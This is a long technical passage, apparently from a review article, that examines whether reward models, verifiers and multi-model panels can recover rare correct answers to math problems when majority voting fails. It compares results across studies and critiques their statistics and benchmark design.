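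The other mistake is to treat repeated runs on a few problems as many problems. When Ma and Zhang required all eight new answers to agree before overriding a vote, answers computed by model-written programs overrode the vote on only eight distinct questions. More accurate helper models did so on five, and less accurate ones on two. Ma and Zhang calculated confidence intervals with the bootstrap, which redraws questions at random from the data. Because the programs caused no regressions, no redraw could contain one, and the interval for their regressions was a single point at zero. Ma and Zhang warn that this doesn't establish zero risk. With no regressions in eight independent questions, the true rate could still be as high as 31% at 95% confidence.

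Resampling whole questions, with all their runs kept together, at least prevents repetition from making the intervals too narrow. The difference can be large. If 30% of blind overrides are rescues, 30 blind overrides on separate problems would match or exceed B's 15 rescues less than 2% of the time. If the 30 overrides were instead three identical runs of ten problems, the chance would be about 15%.

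## Do verifiers recover the right answer when the majority is wrong?

When a majority vote fails on a hard problem, the right answer is often missing from the sampled solutions. Ma and Zhang sampled solutions from three open reasoning models on 150 problems from 2025 and 2026 mathematics contests. The models were an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (R1-8B), gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B. Averaged over the three models, a majority vote among 16 solutions was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 was right 87.7% of the time. A perfect selector could therefore have gained 9.3 percentage points over the vote. When the vote was wrong, the 16 solutions included the right answer only 43% of the time (95% confidence interval 32% to 56%).

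A correct answer that appears once among 16 samples makes up 6% of them. If the solve rate is 1%, a pool of 16 has only a 15% chance of including a correct solution, so this experiment hardly tests solutions that rare. Larger pools would include a correct solution more often, but it could make up a smaller share of the samples.

### Choosing from the pool

In an earlier set of runs, Ma and Zhang had the solver judge the five most common answers in its own pool, four times each. They replaced the majority answer only if the solver rejected it all four times and accepted exactly one alternative all four times. This raised accuracy by 0.1 points. A looser rule changed the answer in only 12 pools, and in six the change depended on a single favourable verdict.

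A stronger model did better, but not consistently. When gpt-oss-120b chose among R1-8B's five most common answers, accuracy rose by 4.9 points on the test problems but fell by 1.1 points on the development problems. Because it received a list of answers, it may have solved the problems itself.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Ma and Zhang showed R1-8B the earlier answers, had it write new solutions, and overrode the majority vote only when the new solutions all agreed. They overrode the vote in 13 of the 353 eligible pools, each time changing a wrong answer to the right one. Some of the 13 may involve the same question.

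### Answers from outside the pool

In Ma and Zhang's main comparison, the final answer is no longer limited to those in the pool. After the vote, they collected eight new responses and changed the answer if enough of them agreed on a different one, with the threshold set at five, six, seven or eight. The new responses came from the same model reasoning again, from Python programs that it wrote, or from one of the other two models, called the helper. The table gives the net change in accuracy in percentage points.

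| Source of the new responses | 5 of 8 agree | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, more reasoning | +0.74 | +0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Same model, executed programs | +2.15 | +2.59 | +2.52 | +1.70 |
| More accurate helper | +8.59 | +5.03 | +3.19 | +0.30 |
| Less accurate helper | −1.19 | −0.67 | +0.22 | +0.52 |

More reasoning by the same model changed almost nothing. When the majority vote was wrong, fewer than five of the new responses agreed on any answer in about 65% of cases, and at least five repeated the wrong answer in 31%.

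Programs helped at every threshold. With five of eight required to agree, they made 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions (right answers changed to wrong ones) per 100 cases. With six required, they made 2.59 rescues and no regressions. To test whether running the code mattered, Ma and Zhang had gpt-oss-20b predict the outputs of its programs without running them. At a threshold where execution had raised accuracy by 3.3 points, the predicted outputs never overrode the vote. However, the gain from execution came from only five distinct questions.

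A more accurate helper made the most rescues, 9.04 per 100 cases at the lowest threshold, but using the helper alone would have worked at least as well. R1-8B gained 7.1 points with gpt-oss-20b as its helper, which left it 4.7 points below gpt-oss-20b's own 16-sample vote. It was also 1.3 points below a vote among the eight helper responses, although that difference is within the margin of error. The most favourable pairing, gpt-oss-20b helped by Qwen3-30B, scored 1.8 points above Qwen3-30B alone, with an interval from −0.7 to 4.4.

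All of these rescues came from solving the problem again, so they don't show whether a model can recognise a correct solution it is given. A test of recognition has to keep the pool of solutions fixed.

### Scoring the reasoning against the answer

A solver normally reads a problem, writes its reasoning and then gives an answer. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (Korman, 2026) trains a second model, the inverse model, to predict the reasoning from the problem and the answer. To verify a solution, the inverse model computes how probable the solver's reasoning is given the solver's own answer, as an average log-probability per token. Verification doesn't require the answer key.

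Training the inverse model only on correct solutions didn't work well, because the model tended to ignore the answer. Korman therefore added a second objective that pushed the average log-probability of correct solutions a set margin above that of wrong solutions to the same problem. So although the score is unusual, the inverse model learned from labeled right and wrong solutions, like an ordinary reward model.

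Both models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, and each pool held 32 solutions. Korman tested them on GSM8K and on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver must combine four given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. On mixed Countdown pools, the inverse model picked a correct solution 96.9% of the time, compared with 75.3% for the vote. On mixed GSM8K pools, it scored 76.5% and the vote 75.4%, a difference that Korman attributes to noise.

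He also split the pools by whether correct solutions were in the minority. The table gives the percentage of pools in which each selector was right.

| Pools | Number | Inverse model | Majority vote | Random pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, correct in minority | 1,387 | 92.9 | 38.8 | 19.6 |
| Countdown, correct in majority | 2,096 | 99.5 | 99.1 | 81.6 |
| GSM8K, correct in minority | 141 | 38.3 | 19.3 | 21.7 |
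| GSM8K, correct in majority | 331 | 92.7 | 99.7 | 84.8 |

Korman describes the minority group as the pools where the solver's consensus is wrong, but on Countdown the vote was right in 38.8% of them, because an answer can win the vote with less than half the samples.

The table still sets a lower bound on the rescues. On Countdown, the vote was wrong in about 849 of the 1,387 pools. The inverse model was right in about 751 more pools than the vote, so it rescued at least 88% of those wrong votes. On GSM8K, the vote was wrong in about 114 of the 141 pools, and the inverse model rescued between 27 and 54 of them. It also made at least 23 regressions in pools where most solutions were correct, so its overall accuracy was about the same as the vote's.

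On GSM8K, the inverse model beat a random pick in both groups, so it can distinguish correct answers from wrong ones somewhat. The result is much weaker than on Countdown, which may be because of the form of the answers.

A Countdown answer can be checked without reading the reasoning. If the numbers are 2, 3, 4 and 6 and the target is 28, simple arithmetic confirms that (6 − 2) × (4 + 3) is correct. A few lines of code could check every solution this way and would pick a correct one from every mixed pool. The inverse model reads the problem and the expression before it scores the reasoning, so it may have learned a version of this check. A GSM8K answer is a single number, and checking it requires following the reasoning or solving the problem.

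Korman gives a similar reason for another difference between the two tasks. He had the inverse model write reasoning from the correct answer and then tested whether the solver could reach that answer from the reasoning. On problems that the solver got right at most a quarter of the time, this worked for 45% of Countdown problems but only 15% of GSM8K problems. He suggests that a full expression reveals much more of the solution's structure than a number does. (GSM8K also has a smaller training set, which may have contributed.)

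Length is another clue on Countdown, where failed attempts tend to be long. Picking the solution with the shortest reasoning scored 86.9%, well above majority vote. The inverse model beat this rule by 6 to 13 points when both drew the same average number of samples, so length can't account for all of its success. A program that evaluates the expressions is the more relevant baseline, and no learned verifier could beat it. The 92.9% figure is therefore poor evidence about problems whose answers are harder to check.

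### An aggregator that writes its own answer

A model can also read all the proposed solutions at once. In *The Majority is not always right*, Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) trained AggLM, a version of Qwen3-1.7B, to read a problem and eight proposed solutions, then write a new solution. They told the model in the prompt that any, all or none of the eight may be correct. During training, they rewarded it when its final answer matched the answer key.

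The table gives accuracy in percent on two contests of 30 problems each. AceMath-72B is a large outcome reward model for mathematics, used here to pick the best of the eight solutions. Qwen3 models can reason at length before writing a solution, but the solver in the last two rows had this turned off.

| Solver | Contest | Single sample | Vote | AceMath-72B | AggLM | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
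| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 50.9 | 67.9 | 56.6 | 70.7 | 76.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HMMT 2024 | 22.5 | 29.0 | 29.6 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | AIME 2024 | 74.2 | 81.6 | 80.3 | 82.4 | 85.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | HMMT 2024 | 41.6 | 44.6 | 38.5 | 53.0 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | AIME 2024 | 11.8 | 18.1 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | HMMT 2024 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 10.2 | 17.0 | 16.1 |

AggLM beat the vote in every row. Zhao and colleagues also grouped the pools by the number of solutions that shared the most common answer. AggLM's advantage was largest when that number was small, and it did about as well as the vote when the number was large. So it helped most when the eight solutions were scattered over many answers and the vote had little to go on. A lone correct solution facing seven copies of one mistake belongs to the other end of the scale, where the average shows no advantage.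 (Equal averages could conceal some rescues offset by regressions.)

AggLM can produce its own answer as well as select one. In the last row it scored 17.0%, above the coverage of 16.1%, which no pure selector could exceed. The margin is tiny, but Zhao and colleagues also give a clear example. None of the eight solutions to a problem about the area of a region in a plane had the right answer, 510. AggLM computed 510 itself and kept that answer after comparing it with the others, which disagreed. In a second example, about making change with coins, one of the eight solutions was correct, and AggLM adopted its answer of 610 after rechecking the count.

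Even in the coin example, it's hard to tell whether the verifier recognised a correct solution or solved the problem with a hint. Either ability would also produce the pattern by group size, since a fresh attempt helps most when the vote is close to a guess.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the solver on the same problems, its single-sample accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at about 50%, far below AggLM's 70.7%, so AggLM must have gained a lot from the eight solutions. But with solutions written without reasoning, AggLM reached only 30.0% on AIME 2024, whereas the same base model got 50.9% from a single attempt with full reasoning. In that setting, discarding the pool and solving the problem afresh would have been more accurate, although a full attempt uses about three times as many tokens as an aggregation. A cleaner test would report results separately for pools with no correct solution, exactly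 one, and several, and would also run AggLM with no solutions at all.

AggLM's accuracy also depended on how often the vote was right in its training pools. When Zhao and colleagues trained it only on pools where the vote was wrong, it got 64.2% on AIME 2024, less than the vote. Adding half as many pools where the vote was right raised this to 70.7%, but adding all such pools raised it only to 66.2%. They argue that training only on pools where the vote was wrong makes rewards too sparse. It could also teach a model to distrust the most common answer, which is always wrong in those pools but usually right elsewhere.

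### When agreement is good evidence

If the aim is just to get more right answers, agreement between different models may be more useful than a verifier. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, drew 12 solutions per problem from Qwen3-235B, then asked three models from other developers, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5, to solve each problem once without seeing those solutions. Each solution's score was the number of these three models that reached the same answer. Ties went to the answer that was more common among the 12 solutions.

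The table compares this panel with other selectors on the same pools, in percent. The last row instead gives the accuracy of a vote among the three models and Qwen3-235B, each answering once, with no pool to choose from.

| Selector | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.2 | 36.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen3-235B scoring its own solutions | 93.2 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 26.3 |
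| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step scores | 94.6 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 32.3 |
| AceMath-72B, outcome scores | 95.6 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 30.3 |
| Agreement with the panel | 96.6 | 56.7 | 40.0 | 35.9 |
| Perfect selector | 98.6 | 56.7 | 43.3 | 53.0 |
| Four models voting, no pool | 95.6 | 70.0 | 43.3 | 36.9 |

The panel matched or beat every reward model, and on AIME 2024 it picked a right answer in every pool that had one. It did so again with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the solver, scoring 83.3% against 63.3% for the majority vote. The AIME sets have only 30 problems each, however, and another table in the paper gives 33.3% for the same panel on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, the panel's lead over AceMath-72B is within noise, but its leads over the two step-scoring reward models that Liu tested are statistically significant.

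Agreement between different models may be stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement between samples from one model. Samples from one model repeat its mistakes. Different models may make different mistakes, in which case their wrong answers differ and only the right one gets several votes. Liu measured how strongly errors were correlated across problems. The average correlation was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for different models in the Qwen family and 0.47 for models from different developers. The errors of different models are therefore less alike than those of repeated samples, but still far from independent.

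Liu also gives a formula for the worst case, in which all M models agree on the same wrong answer. Let p be the chance that a model solves a given problem, and s the chance that a model which fails gives the one wrong answer that the others also favour. Then

chance of a unanimous mistake = s^M × the average of (1 − p)^M over the problems.

With four models, s = 0.5 and p = 0.5 on every problem, the chance of a unanimous mistake is 0.4%. If half the problems have p = 0.9 and half have p = 0.1, the average accuracy is the same, but the chance of a unanimous mistake rises to about 2%. Nearly all of that comes from the hard half. On a problem with p = 0.1, the four models agree on the wrong answer 4.1% of the time and on the right one 0.01% of the time, so a unanimous answer is almost certainly wrong.

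Agreement is therefore strong evidence on problems that most of the models can solve, but it can mislead on problems that are hard for all of them. In Liu's measurements, when the four models all agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on MATH-500 but only 76.9% on GPQA. In one GPQA question about a particle accelerator, all four made the same modelling assumption and answered 2,500 revolutions instead of the reference answer, 3,536. The four models were unanimously wrong on 4.0% of the OlympiadBench problems and 3.0% of the GPQA questions, although Liu describes such shared mistakes as nearly absent from competition mathematics.

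The panel can pick out answers that are rare in the pool, but only if its members reach those answers on their own. Like Ma and Zhang's helpers, it succeeds by solving the problem again. A correct solution that Qwen3-235B finds once in 12 attempts is easy to identify if the other three models routinely solve the problem. If none of them solves it, the solution gets no support, even if its reasoning is sound. Taking the models' own answers would usually have done about as well, and on AIME 2024 it would have done 13 points better than the best possible choice from the pool.

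AceMath-72B gives more direct evidence on whether reward models can recognize correct solutions, because it scored the solutions themselves. On AIME 2024, 17 problems had at least one correct solution among the samples. The majority vote got 11 of them right, and AceMath-72B got all 17. On AIME 2025, the vote missed three problems that had a correct solution, and AceMath-72B recovered only one. AceMath was released in December 2024, so its training data could have included the 2024 exam but not the 2025 one. The vote missed only nine such problems across both exams, which is too few to tell whether this explains the different results. In Zhao and colleagues' test, AceMath-72B also did much worse than the vote on Qwen3-1.7B's AIME 2024 solutions, so its perfect result on that exam doesn't hold for every solver.

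### Correcting the vote with scores

Hybrid methods combine the vote with a verifier's scores. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, tested two of them with a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model on solutions from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. One is the weighted vote. The other, pessimistic verification, takes the average score of the solutions that share an answer and subtracts a penalty that is larger for rare answers:

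value of an answer = average score − α × ln N / (n + 1),

where N is the size of the pool, n is the number of solutions with that answer, and α is a constant, here 0.5. The results for 32 samples are in percent.

| Selector | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted vote | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
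| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

Used alone, the reward model did worse than the vote on three of the four tests, but both hybrids beat the vote on all four. For the hybrids, scoring 32 solutions took about 2% of the computation needed to generate them, whereas a verifier that wrote a long critique of each solution took more computation than generating the solutions did. When total computation was fixed and small, the hybrids did better than the critique-writing verifier, largely because they left more computation for generating solutions. With enough computation, the critique-writing verifier overtook them.

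The gains over the majority vote are modest. On AIME 2025, 2.5 points is less than one problem out of 30. Montgomery and colleagues report margins of error of about half a point, but these come from redrawing samples for the same 30 problems, so they don't account for how the results might vary with different problems.

The hybrids can disagree when the correct answer is rare. In the invented pool from the first section, three of 100 solutions are correct and 40 share a wrong answer. Suppose the verifier scores the correct solutions 0.9, the popular mistake 0.3 and the others 0.1. The weighted vote then returns the popular mistake. Pessimistic verification returns the correct answer, which it values at 0.9 − 0.58 = 0.32, compared with 0.3 − 0.06 = 0.24 for the popular mistake. It can select a fairly rare correct answer if the verifier clearly separates right from wrong.

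With only one correct solution in the pool, the penalty for its answer is 1.15. Even if a flawless verifier gave that solution the maximum score of 1 and all 40 copies of the wrong answer a score of 0, the correct answer would end up at −0.15 and lose to the wrong one at −0.06. The weighted vote would pick the correct answer with those scores, but it would fail if the 40 copies averaged more than 0.025. Both methods discount rare answers to guard against a single wrong solution with an abnormally high score, so they also discount a lone correct one.

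## What happens when the experimenter sets the mix of right and wrong solutions?

In naturally sampled pools, correct solutions become scarcer as problems get harder, so when a verifier fails, it's difficult to tell whether scarcity or difficulty caused the failure. An experimenter can separate the two by building a pool with one correct solution to a problem and k wrong ones, then increasing k while keeping the problem the same. A random pick from this pool is correct with probability 1/(k + 1), which is 50% with one wrong solution, 10% with nine and 7.7% with twelve.

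### Up to twelve wrong solutions

Bateni, Lattanzi and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Thinking Theory*, ran this experiment on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had the model attempt each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems 780 times and chose questions 10 and 12, which it struggled with but sometimes solved. They then gave it each problem again with one correct solution and between 0 and 12 wrong ones, in shuffled order, and it wrote a new answer. They made 30 calls for each number of wrong solutions, with different solutions in every call.

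Accuracy fell as the number of wrong solutions, k, grew. Bateni and colleagues show this in charts but give no table of figures. They compare accuracy with the 1/(k + 1) expected from a random pick and with the model's unaided accuracy on the question.

Both lines matter because the model can solve the problem again. If its unaided accuracy were 20%, it could ignore the supplied solutions and still be right 20% of the time with twelve wrong ones in the prompt. That is well above the 7.7% expected from a random pick, but it wouldn't show that the model can recognise a correct solution. Even a result above both lines could come from a fresh attempt that used the solutions as hints. There is also sampling error. With 30 calls, a measured accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about plus or minus 18 points.

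Prompt length could also explain the decline, since thirteen solutions make a much longer prompt than one. A second test avoided this problem by always supplying five solutions and varying how many were correct. Bateni and colleagues weighted the results by how often each mix would occur among five random samples. The weighted accuracy was about 40% above the unaided level. They take this as a sign that Gemini 2.5 Pro is "a particularly strong verifier", but two questions are weak evidence for that conclusion.

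Correct solutions to these questions probably weren't very rare either. Thirty prompts with five different correct solutions each would need 150 in total. If they all came from the 780 saved attempts, at least 19% of those attempts were correct.

The experiment was meant to support a theory of how many solutions to show a model at once. In one version, each solution is correct with probability x, and the model's accuracy shrinks by a factor q for every solution after the first, as long as at least one is correct. For k solutions,

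success = q^(k − 1) × (1 − (1 − x)^k).

The second factor is the chance that the prompt contains a correct solution. With q = 0.95 and a 30% solve rate, it is best to show six solutions, which gives a 68% success rate. With a 1% solve rate, it is best to show 18, and the success rate is only 7%.

Repeated rounds could do much better. If the model merges two independent solutions at a time, each round changes the success rate from x to q(1 − (1 − x)²). The rate settles at x = 2 − 1/q, or about 95% for q = 0.95, even if it starts at 1%. This requires q to be above one half, the accuracy of a coin toss between one right and one wrong solution. It also assumes that q stays the same as x rises from 1% to 95%, so a model that almost never solves the problem must still pick the right solution of two 95% of the time. Results from two questions with much higher solve rates aren't enough to show that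 it can.

### Nine wrong solutions

Fixed benchmarks cover far more problems. Brown and colleagues used the RewardBench leaderboard to choose their reward model. The mathematics part of RewardBench pairs a correct solution written by a person with a wrong one written by GPT-4. People tend to skip steps, so a reward model can often tell the two apart by style. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduces RewardMATH to fix this.

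RewardMATH sets one correct solution against nine wrong ones for each problem, and a reward model passes only if it scores the correct solution above all nine. The correct solution is a GPT-4 rewrite of the human solution, according to *AceMath* (2024), which introduced the AceMath reward models. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) says the benchmark has 483 problems, and *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) says 14 models supplied solutions. *AceMath* reports accuracies above 95% on RewardBench but about 30% or lower for most reward models on RewardMATH.

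RewardMATH changed both the style of the solutions and their number. A follow-up, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025), tested 14 open reward models on several versions of the benchmark, so the effects of the two changes can be separated. The table shows results for four of the models, in percent. In the "rewritten" columns, GPT-4o rewrote the human solution, and the wrong solutions come from a mix of models. The last column shows best-of-64 accuracy on MATH-500 with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model as the solver.

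| Reward model | Human solution against 1 wrong | Rewritten, against 1 | Rewritten, against 3 | Rewritten, against 9 | Best-of-64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oasst-Pythia-1.4B | 95.1 | 50.6 | 21.4 | 7.0 | 26.2 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 98.7 | 67.5 | 40.2 | 20.5 | 37.8 |
| InternLM2-7B | 94.9 | 75.1 | 55.1 | 37.3 | 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 66.4 | 88.9 | 74.4 | 59.4 | 52.8 |
| Average of all 14 | 75.0 | 64.4 | 41.5 | 24.2 | 38.6 |
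| Random pick | 50 | 50 | 25 | 10 | |

ArmoRM, the reward model whose accuracy barely rose between 100 and 10,000 samples in Brown and colleagues' experiment, looks almost perfect in the first column and rather weak in the second. Oasst did even worse. Its score dropped from 95.1% to 20.2% when Kim and colleagues rewrote the correct solution but kept GPT-4's wrong one, so it had apparently been rewarding brevity.

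Accuracy falls sharply from the second column to the fourth, but a random pick also does worse with more wrong solutions. The average reward model went from 1.3 times as accurate as a random pick to 2.4 times. The fall is also roughly what one would expect from adding wrong solutions. If scores are bell-shaped and equally spread, a verifier that scores a correct solution above one wrong solution 88.9% of the time should score it above nine wrong solutions about 59% of the time. The Qwen model did so 59.4% of the time.

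Oasst is an exception. It scored the correct solution above a single wrong one half the time, but ranked it first among ten only 7% of the time, less often than a random pick would. This can happen when scores vary more among wrong solutions than among correct ones.

Does the benchmark predict which reward models do well at best-of-N? Across the 14, scores on the original human-written pairs explain about 3% of the variation in best-of-64 accuracy. Scores on the rewritten pairs explain 83%, and scores against nine wrong solutions explain 94%. So most of the improvement came from removing the difference in style, and only a little from adding wrong solutions. (The benchmark and the best-of-64 test share the MATH-500 problems. On Gaokao-math, taken from the Chinese college entrance exam, the one-against-nine scores explain 83%.)

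When language-model judges rated RewardMATH solutions one by one, most of those outside the GPT-4 family had close to zero accuracy because they gave all ten solutions the same score, and RewardMATH counts a tie as a failure. Breaking the ties at random would have given them 10%. Their near-zero accuracy therefore means that they couldn't tell the solutions apart, not that they rated the wrong ones higher.

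### RewardBench 2

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) made *RewardBench 2* with new questions, mostly from real users, to avoid problems that reward models might have seen in training. It has 1,865 prompts in six areas. In five of them, a reward model has to pick one right response out of four. (The sixth has questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow.)

Malik and colleagues got the wrong responses to some factual questions by telling a model to make subtle errors. For the 183 mathematics questions, they used responses that models had written normally. They took a majority vote to find sets with one correct and three wrong responses, and checked every set by hand. The vote may have made the mathematics part easier in one respect, because if most models agreed on a wrong answer, the vote would have marked it as correct, and the hand check may then have removed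 the question.

Reward models score about 20 points lower here than on the first RewardBench. Part of the drop is again due to having more responses to choose from. If scores for right and wrong responses were normally distributed with equal variance, a verifier that scores the right response above a single wrong one 90% of the time would pick the right response out of four 78% of the time.

Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B has the highest overall score in the published table, 84.1%, and scores 77.6% on mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores lower overall (79.5%) but higher on mathematics (89.8%), though here too it may have solved the questions itself. These scores are from 2025, but researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026).

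Malik and colleagues also had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses from Tulu 3 8B, an open model, on seven tests including GSM8K and MATH. The reward models' average accuracy on these tests correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. This is good evidence that the benchmark can sort strong reward models from weak ones for ordinary best-of-16. It is weaker evidence about how well they find rare correct solutions, because the average includes many problems where correct responses are common.

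### Style, pool size and order

Constructed pools have their own weaknesses. RewardMATH's correct solutions all come from one rewriting model and its wrong ones from many, so a verifier could gain an advantage by recognising the rewriter's style. *RM-Bench* (2024) avoids this by sampling correct and incorrect solutions from GPT-4o. Its mathematics solutions are also similar in length in the plainest style, averaging 319 tokens when correct and 321 when wrong. But Kim and colleagues found that when all the wrong solutions came from one model, the results depended heavily on the choice of model. Drawing right and wrong solutions from the same several models would deal with both problems, and one of their three-against-three sets does this.

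Hand-edited mistakes are riskier to use in a test. If someone changes one number in a correct solution, the next line may no longer follow from it, and a verifier can spot the break without understanding the problem. A solver's own mistake usually carries through the rest of the solution. Xu and colleagues found that reward models respond strongly to missing steps and to mismatches between question and solution, so testing them on edited mistakes could make them look better than they are.

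Nine wrong solutions are also an easy test for a verifier meant to search hundreds. The bell-curve verifier that picked the one correct solution out of 100 only half the time would score 81% on a benchmark with one correct solution and nine wrong ones. Nine random wrong solutions will rarely include a mistake that occurs once in a thousand samples.

The order of the solutions can affect a model that reads them all together, but not a reward model that reads them one at a time. Bateni and colleagues shuffled the solutions, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) shuffles the four responses in RewardBench 2. When the solutions are shuffled, a model that always picks the first one does no better than a random pick. But with twelve wrong solutions, the correct one has 13 possible positions, and 30 calls try each position only two or three times. Putting the correct solution in every position equally often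 would show whether accuracy depends on its position.

### Changing only whether the wrong solutions agree

None of these benchmarks isolates the effect of consensus. One of RewardBench 2's sample questions gives a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The correct response calls it acute and scalene, and all three wrong responses call it obtuse, so a majority vote would fail. In other sets the three wrong answers may all differ, and a single score for the benchmark averages over both kinds of set.

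A cleaner experiment would keep the problem and the correct solutions fixed and change only whether the wrong solutions share an answer. For example, each pool could have ten solutions, two of them correct. The eight wrong solutions would have eight different answers in the first version and the same answer in the second. In both versions, a random pick is right 20% of the time and a perfect verifier is always right. A majority vote is always right in the first version and never in the second.

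(The pools need at least two correct solutions. With only one, the first version would be a ten-way tie, and the vote would be no better than a random pick.)

An imperfect verifier could even do better when the wrong solutions agree. Suppose a reward model overrates one mistake in ten, always scoring solutions that make it above the correct ones. If the eight wrong solutions make eight different mistakes, the model overrates at least one of them 57% of the time, so best-of-10 succeeds only 43% of the time. If all eight make the same mistake, it succeeds 90% of the time. But if verifiers tend to miss the solver's most common mistakes, the model would overrate the shared mistake more than one time in ten, and the advantage could disappear. The experiment would therefore also test two opposing ideas discussed earlier, that reward models overrate unusual wrong answers and that they share the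 solver's common errors.

Testing a model that reads all ten solutions together requires another control, because a common mistake may be more convincing than an unusual one even when it appears only once. The experimenter could first show the model each wrong solution beside a correct one, then build the two versions from wrong solutions that the model chose over the correct one equally often. The experimenter should also use questions that the model rarely solves on its own.

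No published study appears to have made this comparison. Korman came close by separating pools with a minority of correct solutions from pools with a majority, but the number of correct solutions also changed. Bateni and colleagues' theory leaves out consensus, since accuracy depends only on how many solutions the model is given and whether at least one is correct.

The experiment would take very little compute for reward models that score solutions one at a time. Their scores don't depend on the rest of the pool, so an experimenter can score one large pool once and draw as many small pools from it as needed. The invented pool of 100 from the first section would be large enough, with three correct solutions, 40 copies of one mistake and at least 29 other wrong answers.

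## Do verifiers that reason, run programs or check proofs find rarer solutions?

Problem 11 on the second AIME exam of 2024 asks how many triples of nonnegative integers add up to 300 and also satisfy a cubic equation. The answer is 601. Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, drew 200 solutions to it from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. One was correct, and 124 gave the answer 1. (This Zhao is not the one who led the work on AggLM.)

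The same model then checked every solution 50 times, accepting or rejecting it each time. A solution's score was the share of checks it passed.

| Final answer | Solutions out of 200 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 601 (correct) | 1 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 14 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 10 | 0.38 |
| 1 (most common) | 124 | 0.36 |

The other 19 solutions scored 0.22 or less, so picking the highest score returns the right answer. A weighted vote would almost certainly have failed, because the 124 copies of the wrong answer would have lost only if their scores averaged less than 0.008. Accepting every solution that passed at least half its checks would also have let through the answers 6 and 0.

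The verifier can't simply have solved the problem again and compared answers. A judge that did so at the solver's own success rate would have accepted 601 about 0.5% of the time and the answer 1 about 62% of the time. The checks accepted them 98% and at most 36% of the time, so they must have responded to something else. The verifier didn't just favour three-digit answers either, which are typical of this exam, since 301 and 101 scored below 0.2. It may have remembered the published answer, because the exam is older than this version of the model, but then the solver would probably have found 601 more than once. (The researchers chose this problem as an illustration.)

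In each check, the verifier first rewrote the solution as a theorem with lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. On 120 solutions to six AIME 2023 problems, it rejected 7% of the correct solutions and accepted 7% of the wrong ones. Without the rewriting, those rates were 11% and 12%.

### Comparing the finalists

When the top-scoring solutions are within 5 points of each other and disagree, Zhao and colleagues have the model compare them in pairs. For each pair, it finds where the solutions diverge and decides which is right at each place. It repeats every comparison 100 times, and the solution that wins the most pairings is chosen. The idea is that a model often overlooks a mistake when reading a whole solution but can judge a step when directed to it. These comparisons were not used to find 601, which led by 22 points.

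The table gives the number of problems solved with 200 samples. (LiveBench is a set of mathematics problems and logic puzzles.)

| Test | Problems | Majority vote | Highest score | With comparisons | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, exam II | 15 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 11 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 460 | 457 | 467 | 495 |
| LiveBench Math | 200 | 118 | 125 | 135 | 164 |
| LiveBench Reasoning | 140 | 75 | 94 | 97 | 137 |

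On the AIME exam, the vote chose wrong answers for seven problems whose pools held a correct solution, and the full method solved at least four of them. Comparisons mattered most on MATH-500, where the top three solutions averaged scores of nearly 0.9. This left little room to separate them, and choosing by score alone did slightly worse than the vote. Each result comes from a single run because running all 10,000 checks on one AIME problem would have cost about $650.

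A larger pool also made the verifier more accurate on questions where at least one sample was correct, even though the verifier had more wrong solutions to reject. Zhao and colleagues call this implicit scaling. They explain that a larger pool is more likely to include a correct solution that is well written and so easier to verify. However, they left out questions on which 50 samples would very probably all be wrong, so the finding may not extend to the rarest solutions.

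Models without training in long reasoning were poor at comparing two solutions to find the correct one. Zhao and colleagues collected difficult pairs of one right and one wrong solution from their experiments. OpenAI's GPT-4o picked the right one 43% of the time, which is worse than chance. o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, did so 84.5% of the time.

### Heimdall and the lone correct solution

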